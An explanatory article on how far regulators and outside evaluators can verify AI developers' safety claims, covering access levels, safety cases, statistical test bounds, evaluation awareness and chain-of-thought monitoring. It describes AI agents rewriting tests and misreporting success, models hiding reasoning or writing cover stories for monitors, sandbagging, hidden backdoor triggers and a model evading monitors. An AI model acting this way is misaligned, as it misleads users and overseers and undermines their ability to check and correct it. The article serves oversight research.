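# Can regulators verify what AI developers see inside their own models? The limits of interpretability and monitoring

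## What developers can see in their models and what outsiders can see

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These developers have a great deal of information about their models that nobody else has: the numbers that make up a model, measurements of what it computes on a given input, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and logs of what it did. Several governments now require developers to report on the risks their models pose. Much of the evidence behind these reports is internal information of this kind, which regulators normally don't receive with the report. Independent evaluators, the outside organisations that test a model or a developer's safety practices, can usually send a model questions and read its answers, but often can't do much more.

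Whether an outsider can check what a developer claims to have seen therefore depends partly on access. It also depends on the science, because the methods for reading a model's internals are young and a developer can misread its own model in good faith. The two problems are separate, so a regulator could get full access to worthless evidence or have to take excellent evidence on trust.

### The traces of one task

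Suppose an engineer at a software firm asks an AI agent to find and fix the fault that is making the firm's payment program fail its automated tests. An AI agent is a model that can use tools, such as a code editor, and work through many steps without further instruction.

The earliest trace is the input, which consists of the engineer's request, any standing instructions that the firm or the developer put before it, and later the contents of every file the agent opens. The model converts this text into numbers and runs them through a long series of calculations. The weights are numbers set during training that determine how the model computes, and they stay the same from one task to the next. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally while it processes an input. They differ for every input and are lost afterwards unless someone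 has arranged to save them.

Reasoning models write an explicit chain of thought before they answer, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). Before acting, the agent in this case might write that the rounding test fails, that the rounding code is a tangle, and that changing the test would be quicker. A chain of thought is "raw" if nobody has summarised or filtered it. The agent then makes tool calls, which are commands to open a file, run the tests or replace a line. The result of each command returns to the model as new input, and the loop may repeat hundreds of times. At the end, the engineer gets the output, a message that all tests now pass. This is true but misleading, because the agent rewrote the test and left the fault in place. The change to the test is visible in the tool calls but not in the output.

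Monitors are systems, usually other AI models, that read a model's activations or transcripts and flag suspect behaviour. A transcript is the record of one run, with its inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and outputs. Developers automate monitoring because people cannot keep up. In work from the time of its o3-mini model, OpenAI called it impractical, if not impossible, for a person to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a superior programmer. The company also reports that monitoring a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. The stored log keeps each flag, such as "agent edited a test file", with the transcript, the date and the model version.

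Most of this is text that a patient person could read, but the weights and activations are numbers, with no labels to show which ones relate to tests or rounding. Interpretability methods explain a model's behaviour from its weights and activations. A common tool is the probe, a simple classifier that detects a property from activations. To build one for the payment case, a researcher would collect activations from many runs in which an agent tampered with a test and many in which it did not, train a classifier to separate the two sets, and apply it to new runs.

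### Who can read them

The following is a rough composite of what developers and outsiders can usually see in a proprietary model in 2026. The details depend on what each developer agrees to.

| Material | Developer's authorised staff | Independent evaluator | Government body | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output | Yes, within privacy rules | In its own tests | In its own tests, if it runs any | In a user's own sessions |
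| Weights | Yes, a restricted group | Rarely | Rarely | No |
| Activations | Yes, if someone records them | Rarely | Rarely | No |
| Raw chain of thought | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Usually not |
| Tool calls | Yes | In its own tests | In its own tests | Often in part, in a user's own sessions |
| Monitor flags | Yes | Rarely | Mostly through the developer's reports | Only what the developer publishes |
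| Stored logs of internal use | Yes | By special arrangement | Mostly through summaries and incident reports | Only what the developer publishes |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators' access depends on the developer's discretion and often stops at sending queries, while access to model internals, source code, training data and internal test results is "currently highly limited". However, when a developer publishes a model's weights, as Meta did with Llama 2, anyone with suitable computers can record the model's activations, though they still can't see the developer's own logs. Some evaluators also negotiate more access than usual. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has stated that OpenAI let it test GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards before release, as a commenter points out under the forum post *Model access for third-parties*.

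### Four kinds of access

The standard vocabulary for this comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024), which borrowed part of it from software testing.

With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. That is enough to give a coding agent 500 bugs to fix, each of which it could appear to fix by editing the tests, and count how often it does so. This method can find failures but can't rule them out, because there are far too many possible inputs to try.

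Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as some activations or the probabilities the model assigns to its possible next words. Those probabilities help an evaluator search for prompts that produce a harmful answer. Even when the model refuses, the evaluator can see whether a change of wording made the harmful answer more likely and keep adjusting the prompt in that direction.

White-box access gives an auditor full access to a model, including its weights, activations and gradients (which measure how a small change in an input or a weight would alter the result), and the ability to modify it. Casper and colleagues illustrate its use with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model answers differently once a user mentions being conservative or liberal. An outside auditor can compare sample answers for signs of pandering,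 but one with white-box access can also train a classifier to tell from the model's internal representations which of the two the user claimed to be. If no classifier can do this, the model apparently does not carry the information forward, and this is stronger evidence of its absence than any number of sample answers. However, a classifier may also find nothing because it is a poor one, and Casper and colleagues call these methods imperfect.

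Outside-the-box access covers information about the model: training data, code, documentation, internal test results and conversations with staff. It lets outsiders audit the training data, for example. Researchers who audited widely used public datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

White-box access includes everything that grey-box access offers, and grey-box access includes black-box access, but outside-the-box access is separate from all three. An evaluator with all of a model's weights would therefore still not know what the model did inside the company last month, because that information is in the logs.

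Sources also define these labels differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts the ability to retrain a model on custom data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues say it requires white-box access. The 2026 paper also notes that black-box access sometimes includes the chain of thought. An evaluation report that says only "grey-box access" therefore doesn't tell readers exactly what access the evaluators had. Casper and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their exact access and methods.

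Black-box testing is still valuable. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends it as the minimum for any informative audit, arguing that its results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. Documents and training data do not offer that. The dispute is over when a regulator needs more than the minimum. The obvious candidates are claims that something is absent, such as a hidden objective.

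### Every number, and no explanation

A developer may have a trace or other internal evidence from a model without being able to learn anything reliable from it. Even if the developer does learn something reliable, an outsider may not be able to confirm it.

Developers can have full access to a model without understanding its behaviour, as a harmless case at OpenAI shows. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their answers. Mentions of "goblin" rose by 175 percent after that model's launch, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI had all the models' weights and could have recorded any activation, but the explanation it eventually published draws on usage figures and training records instead. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin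 mentions. A reward signal in that personality's training had happened to favour creature metaphors, and a feedback loop then spread the habit to other modes. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but its goblin rate still rose. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a search through the example answers used to train that model, which found many goblins and gremlins, along with other creatures.

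OpenAI's explanation of the habit relies on training data, rewards and usage statistics, which are all outside-the-box information, though OpenAI does not claim that the answer could never have been found in the weights. It began looking because millions of users could see the habit. A developer would not have had that reason to look for a habit that appeared rarely, or only in the company's internal work.

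A model's written reasoning can also be an unreliable guide to why it behaves as it does. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely or written a deceptive "cover story" for the monitors. Anonymous reports are weak evidence of how common this behaviour is, but they are enough to show that a developer can read a full, unfiltered chain of thought and still be misled by it.

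Outsiders may be unable to confirm a developer's conclusion about its model even when the developer may well be right. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded some models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. A model graded on its reasoning may learn to leave things out of it. The accidental grading affected 1.5 percent of the training runs of GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* considers a scenario in which the model had occasionally written down misaligned goals and training taught it to stop mentioning them. The reviewer finds it plausible that OpenAI staff already know this did not happen, since they or their monitors read enough transcripts to have noticed. But the public evidence does not rule it out, so the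 reviewer had to leave the question open. On one point in the analysis, OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought a possibility was unlikely but could not share their justification.

### The regulator's position

A regulator who relies on a developer's report is usually in a worse position than that reviewer. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on the most capable models, both require large developers to submit regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks arising from their internal use of models. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that the laws do not require the underlying test data, methods or raw incident logs, and that neither law provides a way to verify the summaries. If a developer reported that its coding agent rarely tampers with tests, the regulator could not see how many runs that covered,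 who chose the tasks, or what the monitor was set to flag. Nor could the regulator tell an honest mistake from a deliberate omission. In American nuclear regulation, by contrast, inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data.

Outsiders can learn about a product on the market from user complaints, researchers' tests and competitors' comparisons. They have none of these sources for a model that only the developer's staff can use, and the most capable model at any given time is often available only to staff. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*). Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in internal use from 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April. It had no plans at that point for general release, because the model could find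 and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. These lags vary a good deal and have not consistently grown. METR had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its launch, though OpenAI's own testing may have begun earlier.

A regulator would support some of the reasons for using a model internally first, since safety testing takes time and a dangerous capability is a good reason to hold a model back. Other reasons are commercial. A model that speeds up AI research is worth more to a developer if its rivals do not have it, and a public release lets competitors train cheaper models on its answers. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and 20 percent expected public release. Participants also named pressures against keeping models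 internal, including the need for revenue, leaks, and a culture of boasting about capabilities. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises the possibility that companies will use their most advanced systems only internally until they retire them.

By November 2026 that possibility was being discussed openly. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were arguing over whether to keep future models internal or stop training new ones. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) stresses that neither company had announced a general halt. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra only a week earlier. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

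Internal models often run with fewer safeguards than public ones and with more permissions, such as write access to the company's code. Using them internally also produces evidence that pre-release testing does not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long-running tasks. After staff observed failures that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, OpenAI paused access and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring some access. An outsider given only those evaluations would have missed the failures too.

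## Deciding which claims the evidence could support

A regulator can't check a developer's claim that its coding agent "rarely" tampers with tests, because almost any record would fit that word. The first step in verification is therefore to state the claim precisely. For example, the developer might claim with 95 percent confidence that one named version of the model, with a given set of tools and standing instructions, edits a test without permission in fewer than 3 of every 1,000 repair tasks like those the company's engineers gave it in September.

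A claim has to name the model version it covers because developers keep training their models. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) offers a proof that no black-box test, even with unlimited queries, can guarantee how a model will behave after an update. Two models with different weights may give the same answer to every input, yet a harmless update can bring out bad behaviour in only one of them. A test result for September's version therefore doesn't automatically apply to October's.

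The claim also has to define what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares three definitions, ranging from one that counts only harmful answers to a broad one that also counts non-refusals and gibberish. For the coding agent, someone would have to decide whether deleting a duplicate test counts as tampering.

The claims a result can support also depend on what the developer counts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that on 4 of 328 prompts the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. Users receive individual responses, so the rate that matters to them is the share of responses that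 are harmful, which readers can't calculate from the card.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers who make safety claims at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, attach a "claim inventory" listing each claim, its scope and the material a reviewer needs to evaluate it. Researchers who can't show that material to anyone, even in confidence, would have to narrow the claim. They could still mention the result as context, but not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release. A regulator could apply the same rule to a developer's report.

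### Four kinds of claim

The evidence a claim needs depends on what kind of claim it is.

| Claim | Example | What would support it | What could undermine that support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capability is present | The agent can find unknown software flaws | One success that others can reproduce | A scoring error, or a leaked answer |
| A failure rate is below a bound | The agent tampers with tests in under 0.3 percent of runs | Many independent runs on realistic tasks | Runs that resemble each other, or differ from real use |
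| A safeguard works | The monitor catches tampering | Planted violations and determined attempts at evasion | A method of evasion that nobody tried |
| A property is absent | The agent has no hidden objective | Several lines of evidence, including some from inside the model | A model that hides the property in tests |

The easiest claim to support is that a model has a capability, because one reproducible success is enough. Regulators more often receive absence claims, which say that a model lacks a dangerous capability or falls below some threshold. The value of an absence claim depends on how hard the evaluators tried to draw the capability out. Vishwarupe and colleagues find that when a developer reports that outside testers got no meaningful help from a model with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer almost never publishes the test protocol or the reason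 for the threshold.

Claims about safeguards depend on which attacks the testers tried. A model may refuse a harmful request in plain English but answer it when the user puts it in the past tense, translates it or encodes it. A model that resists every known attack may only have learned to recognise those attacks. Kaur therefore recommends reporting the difference between the success rate of known attacks and that of attack families the developer held back from training.

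### Safety cases

Developers of safety-critical systems combine such claims in a safety case. According to the standard definition in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Safety cases were first formalized in the United Kingdom and have since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Engineers are supposed to start one when development begins and keep it current until they retire the system.

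A safety case has claims, evidence and arguments that connect the two. Suppose a developer claims that its engineers can safely let the agent change payment code. It supports this with two narrower claims: the agent tampers with tests in fewer than 0.3 percent of runs, and a monitor catches at least 90 percent of tampering. The evidence consists of test runs for the tampering rate and planted violations for the monitor. The argument is that if both claims hold, fewer than 0.03 percent of runs end in undetected tampering.

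The calculation assumes that the monitor catches the agent's own tampering as often as it caught the planted examples. This assumption is the weak point in the case, and a reviewer who checked only the evidence would overlook it. If the agent tampers mainly in ways the monitor tends to miss, the conclusion can be wrong even if both test results are accurate.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes "mechanistic" evidence, which explains a model's behaviour, among the kinds of evidence used in AI safety cases. In practice, most of the evidence is still behavioural, so it matters which claims behavioural evidence can support.

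### No failures in 1,000 runs

Suppose an evaluator gives the agent 1,000 repair tasks and it never tampers with a test. If the true tampering rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5 percent. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives the general formula, 1 − δ^(1/N), where N is the number of trials and δ is the accepted chance of error. Here the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.3 percent. Statisticians approximate it by dividing 3 by the number of clean trials, a shortcut called the rule of three.

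If the company runs the agent 10 million times, a failure rate of 0.3 percent would produce an expected 30,000 cases of tampering. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but 1,000 clean runs can't rule out 30,000. The evaluator would need about 30 million clean runs to lower the bound to one expected failure in 10 million runs.

A clean result over 1,000 runs is good evidence against common failures. A model that fails once in 100 runs would almost certainly have failed at least once in 1,000. A model that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 37 percent chance of a clean result, and one that fails once in 10,000 has a 90 percent chance. Kaur calculates how many clean prompts a regulator would need to tell a model with a given harm rate from one with half that rate, if the regulator starts from even odds and treats an unsafe release as 100 times as bad as a needless delay. The regulator would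 need 915 at a rate of 1 in 100 and 92,097 at a rate of 1 in 10,000. Kaur concludes that current public test sets are adequate for common harms and several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

Even the 0.3 percent figure is too optimistic if the runs aren't independent. Test writers often produce many variations on a few templates, and a model that handles one variation well will probably handle the others well too. If the 1,000 tasks came from 40 templates with 25 variations each, and results within a template had a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction would divide the sample by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1, or 3.4. The evaluator would then have the equivalent of about 294 independent runs and an upper bound of roughly 1 percent, which means there could be up to about 100,000 failures in 10 million runs. Kaur regards this correction as an approximation. Attacks by human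 experts need even more care, because 100 prompts from one person, each based on the last answer, count as one trial.

Evaluators don't have to fix the number of runs in advance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a method that keeps updating an upper bound on the chance that the next run will reveal a failure nobody has seen before. Testing can stop once this bound falls below a preset threshold. The simplest form of the method requires inputs to be drawn independently from the same source.

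These calculations cover real use only if the test tasks resemble real tasks. A model could pass every task in the pool the evaluator drew from and still fail on most of what users ask. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. Most of those queries were ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the test prompts match real attacks. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which develops bounds of this kind for agents, warns that their main risk is being misused as unconditional safety claims, because they depend on assumptions that audits do not test.

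### Why good behaviour does not establish absence

More runs would lower the bound on a failure rate. They may do nothing for the claim that a model has no hidden objective. The argument goes as follows:

1. A behavioural test produces only a record of what the model did on a finite number of inputs.
2. A model with a hidden objective could behave, on every one of those inputs, exactly as a model without one would.
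3. For such a model, a clean record is just as probable as it is for a model with no hidden objective.
4. A record supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under that hypothesis.
5. A clean record therefore gives no support to the claim that the model has no hidden objective over the claim that it has one and hides it.

A regulator can quantify this with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the clean record if the model has a hidden objective, divided by the probability of the same record if it doesn't. Multiplying the prior odds of a hidden objective by this ratio gives the updated odds. If the ratio is 1, a regulator who put the chance of a hidden objective at 5 percent before the tests should still put it at 5 percent afterwards, no matter how many tests the record includes.

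*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a version of this under three assumptions: the evaluator sees behaviour on only a finite set of inputs, a model's behaviour can depend on cues that correlate with testing, and there are two possible models that behave identically on every test input but differently elsewhere. The result depends mostly on the last assumption. Such a pair always exists in theory, since no finite test covers every input, but the theorem doesn't address how likely training is to produce the deceptive model. Santos-Grueiro presents the result as conditional and does not regard behavioural tests as uninformative.

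A simulation in the same paper shows how large the difference can be. Simulated agents had to cross a grid containing lava, and in the test layouts visible guardrails always lined the bridge. The first agent always avoided lava. The second avoided it only when it saw guardrails, and otherwise took a shortcut. In 100,000 test runs each, the first failed 0.009 percent of the time and the second 0.008 percent, so an evaluator could not have told them apart by their failure rates. When the guardrails were missing from half the layouts, the first failed 0.024 percent of the time and the second 48 percent.

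The argument's weakest assumption is that the model hides its objective perfectly. Suppose a model with a hidden objective would hide it perfectly with probability h, and would otherwise pass all the tests with probability s. If a model without a hidden objective always passes, the likelihood ratio is h + (1 − h)s. More testing pushes s towards zero but does not change h. If h is 0.1, unlimited testing can reduce the regulator's 5 percent probability of a hidden objective to about 0.5 percent. If h is 0.9, it can only reduce it to about 4.5 percent. So people who disagree about what clean tests show may be disagreeing about h.

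The value of h may be low. To hide perfectly, a model must recognise every test or behave well whenever it is unsure, and evaluators can make this harder by making tests look like real use. Santos-Grueiro shows that the probability of any action can differ between tests and real use by at most √(2I), where I measures how much the available cues reveal about which setting the model is in, and is one bit if they reveal everything. This limit is loose. If the cues reveal only 0.005 bits, the probability can still differ by 10 percentage points, and ruling out a difference of 0.3 points would require cues that reveal less than five millionths of a bit. No evaluator could therefore show that a test was realistic enough to exclude rare failures.

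Santos-Grueiro also trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to give one label when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and another when told it was in real use. It did this perfectly with the original wording. With reworded instructions, it failed to produce either label about two thirds of the time, which would have made a tester suspicious, but it gave the "real use" label only once in 2,880 attempts. Rewording the test showed that the model was brittle, but not what it had learned to do. Because the model was small and trained to output labels, this is weak evidence about how a much more capable model would hide something.

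A model may also pass tests without recognising them as tests, if its bad behaviour depends on a rare trigger. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates that an evaluator who samples at random needs on average 1/ε queries to hit a trigger that occurs with probability ε. A 95 percent chance of hitting a one-in-a-million trigger takes about 3 million queries. If the trigger inputs are scattered at random, choosing queries cleverly doesn't make any one of them more likely to hit. If the trigger works like a secret password, then under standard cryptographic assumptions an evaluator who doesn't have the password couldn't feasibly find it. These are worst cases, and someone would have to supply the password. Rare triggers can also arise without anyone intending them, as when a self-driving car is tested on data that include little snow and its buyer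 lives where it snows all winter.

Kaur suggests measuring how well a test exposes a property by running the test on a reference model known to have that property. Suppose a full red-teaming campaign exposes 90 percent of such models and wrongly flags 10 percent of acceptable ones. A campaign that finds nothing then cuts the odds that the model has the property by a factor of nine. Kaur says that developers routinely build such reference models and almost never report the result. But the measured detection rate would overstate the test's reliability if the model under test were better at recognising tests than the reference model.

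### When models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark all produced text speculating about whether they were being tested. Researchers have also found signs of this recognition in a model's activations when its output did not mention it.

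A model that mentions a test might have behaved the same way without noticing it. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in detecting deception, investigated this with OpenAI, using OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The researchers edited o3's written reasoning and measured how often it then took covert actions. When they removed reasoning about being in a test, the rate rose from 13.2 percent to 24.2 percent. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5 percent to 18.6 percent. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, the results are evidence that awareness of being tested affects behaviour, not just that the two are correlated. The experiment required the ability to rewrite the model's reasoning, which ordinary black-box access does not provide.

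An evaluator who relied on the unedited runs would have put o3's rate of covert action at 13.2 percent, a little over half the rate without the test-aware reasoning. Even so, o3's awareness of being tested was far from hiding its covert behavior completely. Apollo expects more capable models to hide their awareness better, which would make a 2025 model a poor guide to those of late 2026. Apollo also has an interest in the outcome, since it tests models for developers and cites the experiment to argue that evaluators need deeper access.

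If evaluation awareness let the payment agent distinguish the 1,000 test tasks from the 10 million real ones, the 0.3 percent bound would describe only its behaviour in tests, and the clean result would set no limit on tampering in real use.

Researchers differ over how much behavioural evidence is still worth. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes Dan Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from tests about how models behave outside the tested settings. But he also sees "pretty strong evidence" that current models are not gaming their tasks for the sake of a very long-term goal. He makes this absence claim only about current models, so it would have to be made again for the next ones, which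 may be better at hiding such goals.

### The audit gap

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that governments are asking for claims that a model lacks certain properties, and accepting behavioural evidence as support for those claims. They consider such evidence sufficient to assess bias, to assess robustness within stated limits, and to show that a capability is present. For claims that a model has no hidden objectives or is not deceptive, they also want evidence from inside the model, though they concede that interpretability is not yet mature enough to supply it alone.

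They call a safety claim "fragile", even though it may be true, if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim. A claim based on a probe result that only the developer can reproduce is fragile, even if the probe is excellent. So is a claim that the model has no hidden objective if the developer's evidence is a thousand clean runs, even if anyone can repeat them.

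Their "audit gap" is the distance between the access that a law or standard assumes and the access that independent evaluators routinely have. To measure it, they coded 21 laws, standards and voluntary frameworks. For each, they asked what the text requires developers to show, what would have to be true of the model for this to be meaningful, what evidence the text accepts, and what access that evidence assumes. They rated an entry green if evaluators could routinely verify the claims, amber if verification was partial or depended on special access arrangements, and red if the necessary access was not in use at scale. Three entries were rated red and sixteen amber. Singapore's AI Verify testing scheme was part green and part amber, and a United Nations resolution received no rating.

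This coding depends heavily on judgement. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the primary legal texts and relied on secondary sources for the rest. They also mention four red entries in their discussion, but the table has three. More seriously, the colours do not follow from the definition. They code California's SB 53 as assuming behavioural tests and documents. Outside evaluators already get roughly that, so the gap should be close to zero. They rate it red because they take its reporting duties to imply claims, such as the absence of hidden objectives, that tests and documents cannot verify. Someone who thinks the law only requires developers to describe and disclose their own assessments would rate it differently.

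Seth and Sankarapu's result held when they recoded five debatable entries, but they kept the assumption most open to dispute, that these instruments call for absence claims. They also acknowledge that the gap may be partly deliberate, since regulators in other fields often require documented procedures and incident reports because they can't verify outcomes. The inventory is therefore weak evidence of how many laws demand more than evaluators can check, though the mismatch between absence claims and behavioural evidence doesn't depend on the count.

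When a developer can't support an absence claim, it can sometimes make a claim about a safeguard instead. AI control researchers design rules for using a model that are meant to limit harm even if the model has bad aims. The payment agent's developer could replace its claim that the agent has no hidden objective with a claim that no change to payment code goes live until a monitor and an engineer have checked it. Evaluators can test the new claim by planting bad changes and counting how many get through. Seth and Sankarapu reply that laws often require information about the model itself, and that a control measure limits risk only while the developer keeps to it.

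## Reading the model's written reasoning

An evaluator who wants evidence from inside the payment agent would normally start with its chain of thought, because that is the easiest such evidence to get. The agent already writes this text as it works, and a person can read it without special tools. A developer can also build a monitor by giving another model the text and a question about it, which takes much less preparation than a probe.

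Written reasoning can also settle questions that actions leave open. If the agent reports that it couldn't find the fault, its tool calls may look the same whether it failed or didn't try hard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the flagship model the company released that September, cites deliberate underperformance as a case where actions alone would rarely be conclusive. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers invest in monitoring reasoning alongside other safety methods, but warns that such monitoring misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity to do it may be fragile.

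### Legible, faithful and monitorable

Reasoning is legible if a reader can follow it, and faithful if it reflects what caused the answer. It is monitorable if reading it lets someone predict or catch the behaviour they care about.

Suppose the payment agent rewrites a test because that is quicker than fixing the fault, but writes that the test was out of date. This reasoning is legible but unfaithful, because it misstates why the agent changed the test. A monitor could still catch the tampering, since the agent wrote that it was changing a test, but it would get the motive wrong. If the agent changes the test and writes nothing, its reasoning contains no false statement, but a monitor that reads only the reasoning could not detect the change.

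Monitorability also depends on the monitor. On coding tasks that had no honest solution, GPT-6 Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code organisation, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, more openly described bypassing the constraint. OpenAI attributes Astra's lower monitorability score on these tasks mostly to the monitor's threshold for flagging reasoning as suspicious, and partly to the milder wording. A stricter monitor might have caught more from the same text, but with more false alarms. A developer that claims its model's reasoning is monitorable should say which monitor it used and for which behaviour.

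### Planting a hint

Nobody can look up the cause of a model's answer, so researchers supply a cause themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the options. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

Suppose a model picks the hinted option on 100 of 1,000 questions without the hint and on 400 with it. The hint then accounts for roughly 300 answers. If the written reasoning mentions using the hint in 75 of those, the model's faithfulness score is 25 percent. Researchers need the runs without the hint because a model's answer sometimes changes by chance.

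Anthropic published the best-known results of this kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it used one, and R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, did so in 39 percent. Both models are now several generations old. This was also a hard test of faithfulness, because a model can follow a hint without writing down any steps. The results are good evidence that a model can leave an influence out of its written reasoning, but weak evidence that it could carry out a long plan without writing about it.

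OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra include planted changes of the same kind, though the company reports a combined score instead of a rate of admission. In one set of health questions, the planted change shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale, even when Astra reasoned at length. But its final answers to the same questions cited the planted material more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so the answers contained information that the reasoning left out.

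Apollo Research cites Anthropic's figures on a narrower kind of omission, in which a model recognises a test but doesn't write that it has. Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, one of its 2026 models, found unwritten signs of this recognition in 6.5 percent of cases and written signs in 0.8 percent. The comparison depends on the accuracy of the tools Anthropic used to read the model's activations. If they were roughly right, someone reading only the written reasoning would have missed most of the recognition.

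### How OpenAI measures monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test suite. A model does a task, a monitor reads some record of the run and answers a question about the run, and a grader checks that answer against the truth. The question might be whether a planted hint influenced the result, which theorem the model used on a problem that only a few theorems can solve, or whether the model cheated on a coding task.

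The score has to penalise false alarms as well as misses. OpenAI uses g-mean², which is essentially the share of bad runs the monitor catches multiplied by the share of good runs it clears. A monitor that catches 90 percent of tampering and clears 80 percent of honest runs scores 0.72. One that flags every run scores zero because it clears no honest runs, and one that guesses at random can't average more than 0.25.

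Some of the samples may be small, because OpenAI leaves out a result on cheating and similar behaviour only if it has fewer than three positive cases. With exactly three, the monitor's detection rate can only be 0%, about 33%, about 67% or 100%, so a regulator shouldn't read much into differences between models on such a test.

### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was substantially less monitorable than that of earlier models. The decrease appeared in ordinary tests, in which nobody encouraged the model to hide anything. Most of it occurred because Astra wrote shorter reasoning, and sometimes none. When OpenAI compared reasoning of the same length, the gap mostly disappeared for long reasoning, though it remained in two sets of tests.

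At the same medium setting, Astra wrote much less reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and scored lower in almost every test. Comparing the models at equal reasoning lengths helps find the cause, but users don't get equal lengths. A regulator should ask how long the reasoning was in the developer's tests and how long it is in the product.

Monitors that saw only Astra's actions did better than they had with GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test this was because Astra was worse at concealing a violation, so that improvement offers little reassurance. Monitors that saw both reasoning and actions, as OpenAI's production system does, generally did worse than they had with Sol.

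The evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes mostly from adversarial tests in which OpenAI told it to do so. Astra could deliberately underperform without alerting a monitor built to detect that, and it could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. In one evaluation, just telling Astra about a monitor could lead it to shorten its reasoning, which occasionally let it escape detection. But on a set of sabotage tasks in a copy of OpenAI's systems, it almost never got past a sensitive monitor that checked the whole run.

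A model that evades monitors when instructed to can evade them, but it might not do so unprompted. The finding therefore casts more doubt on the monitor's reliability than on the model's aims. OpenAI still released Astra because it behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's other tests.

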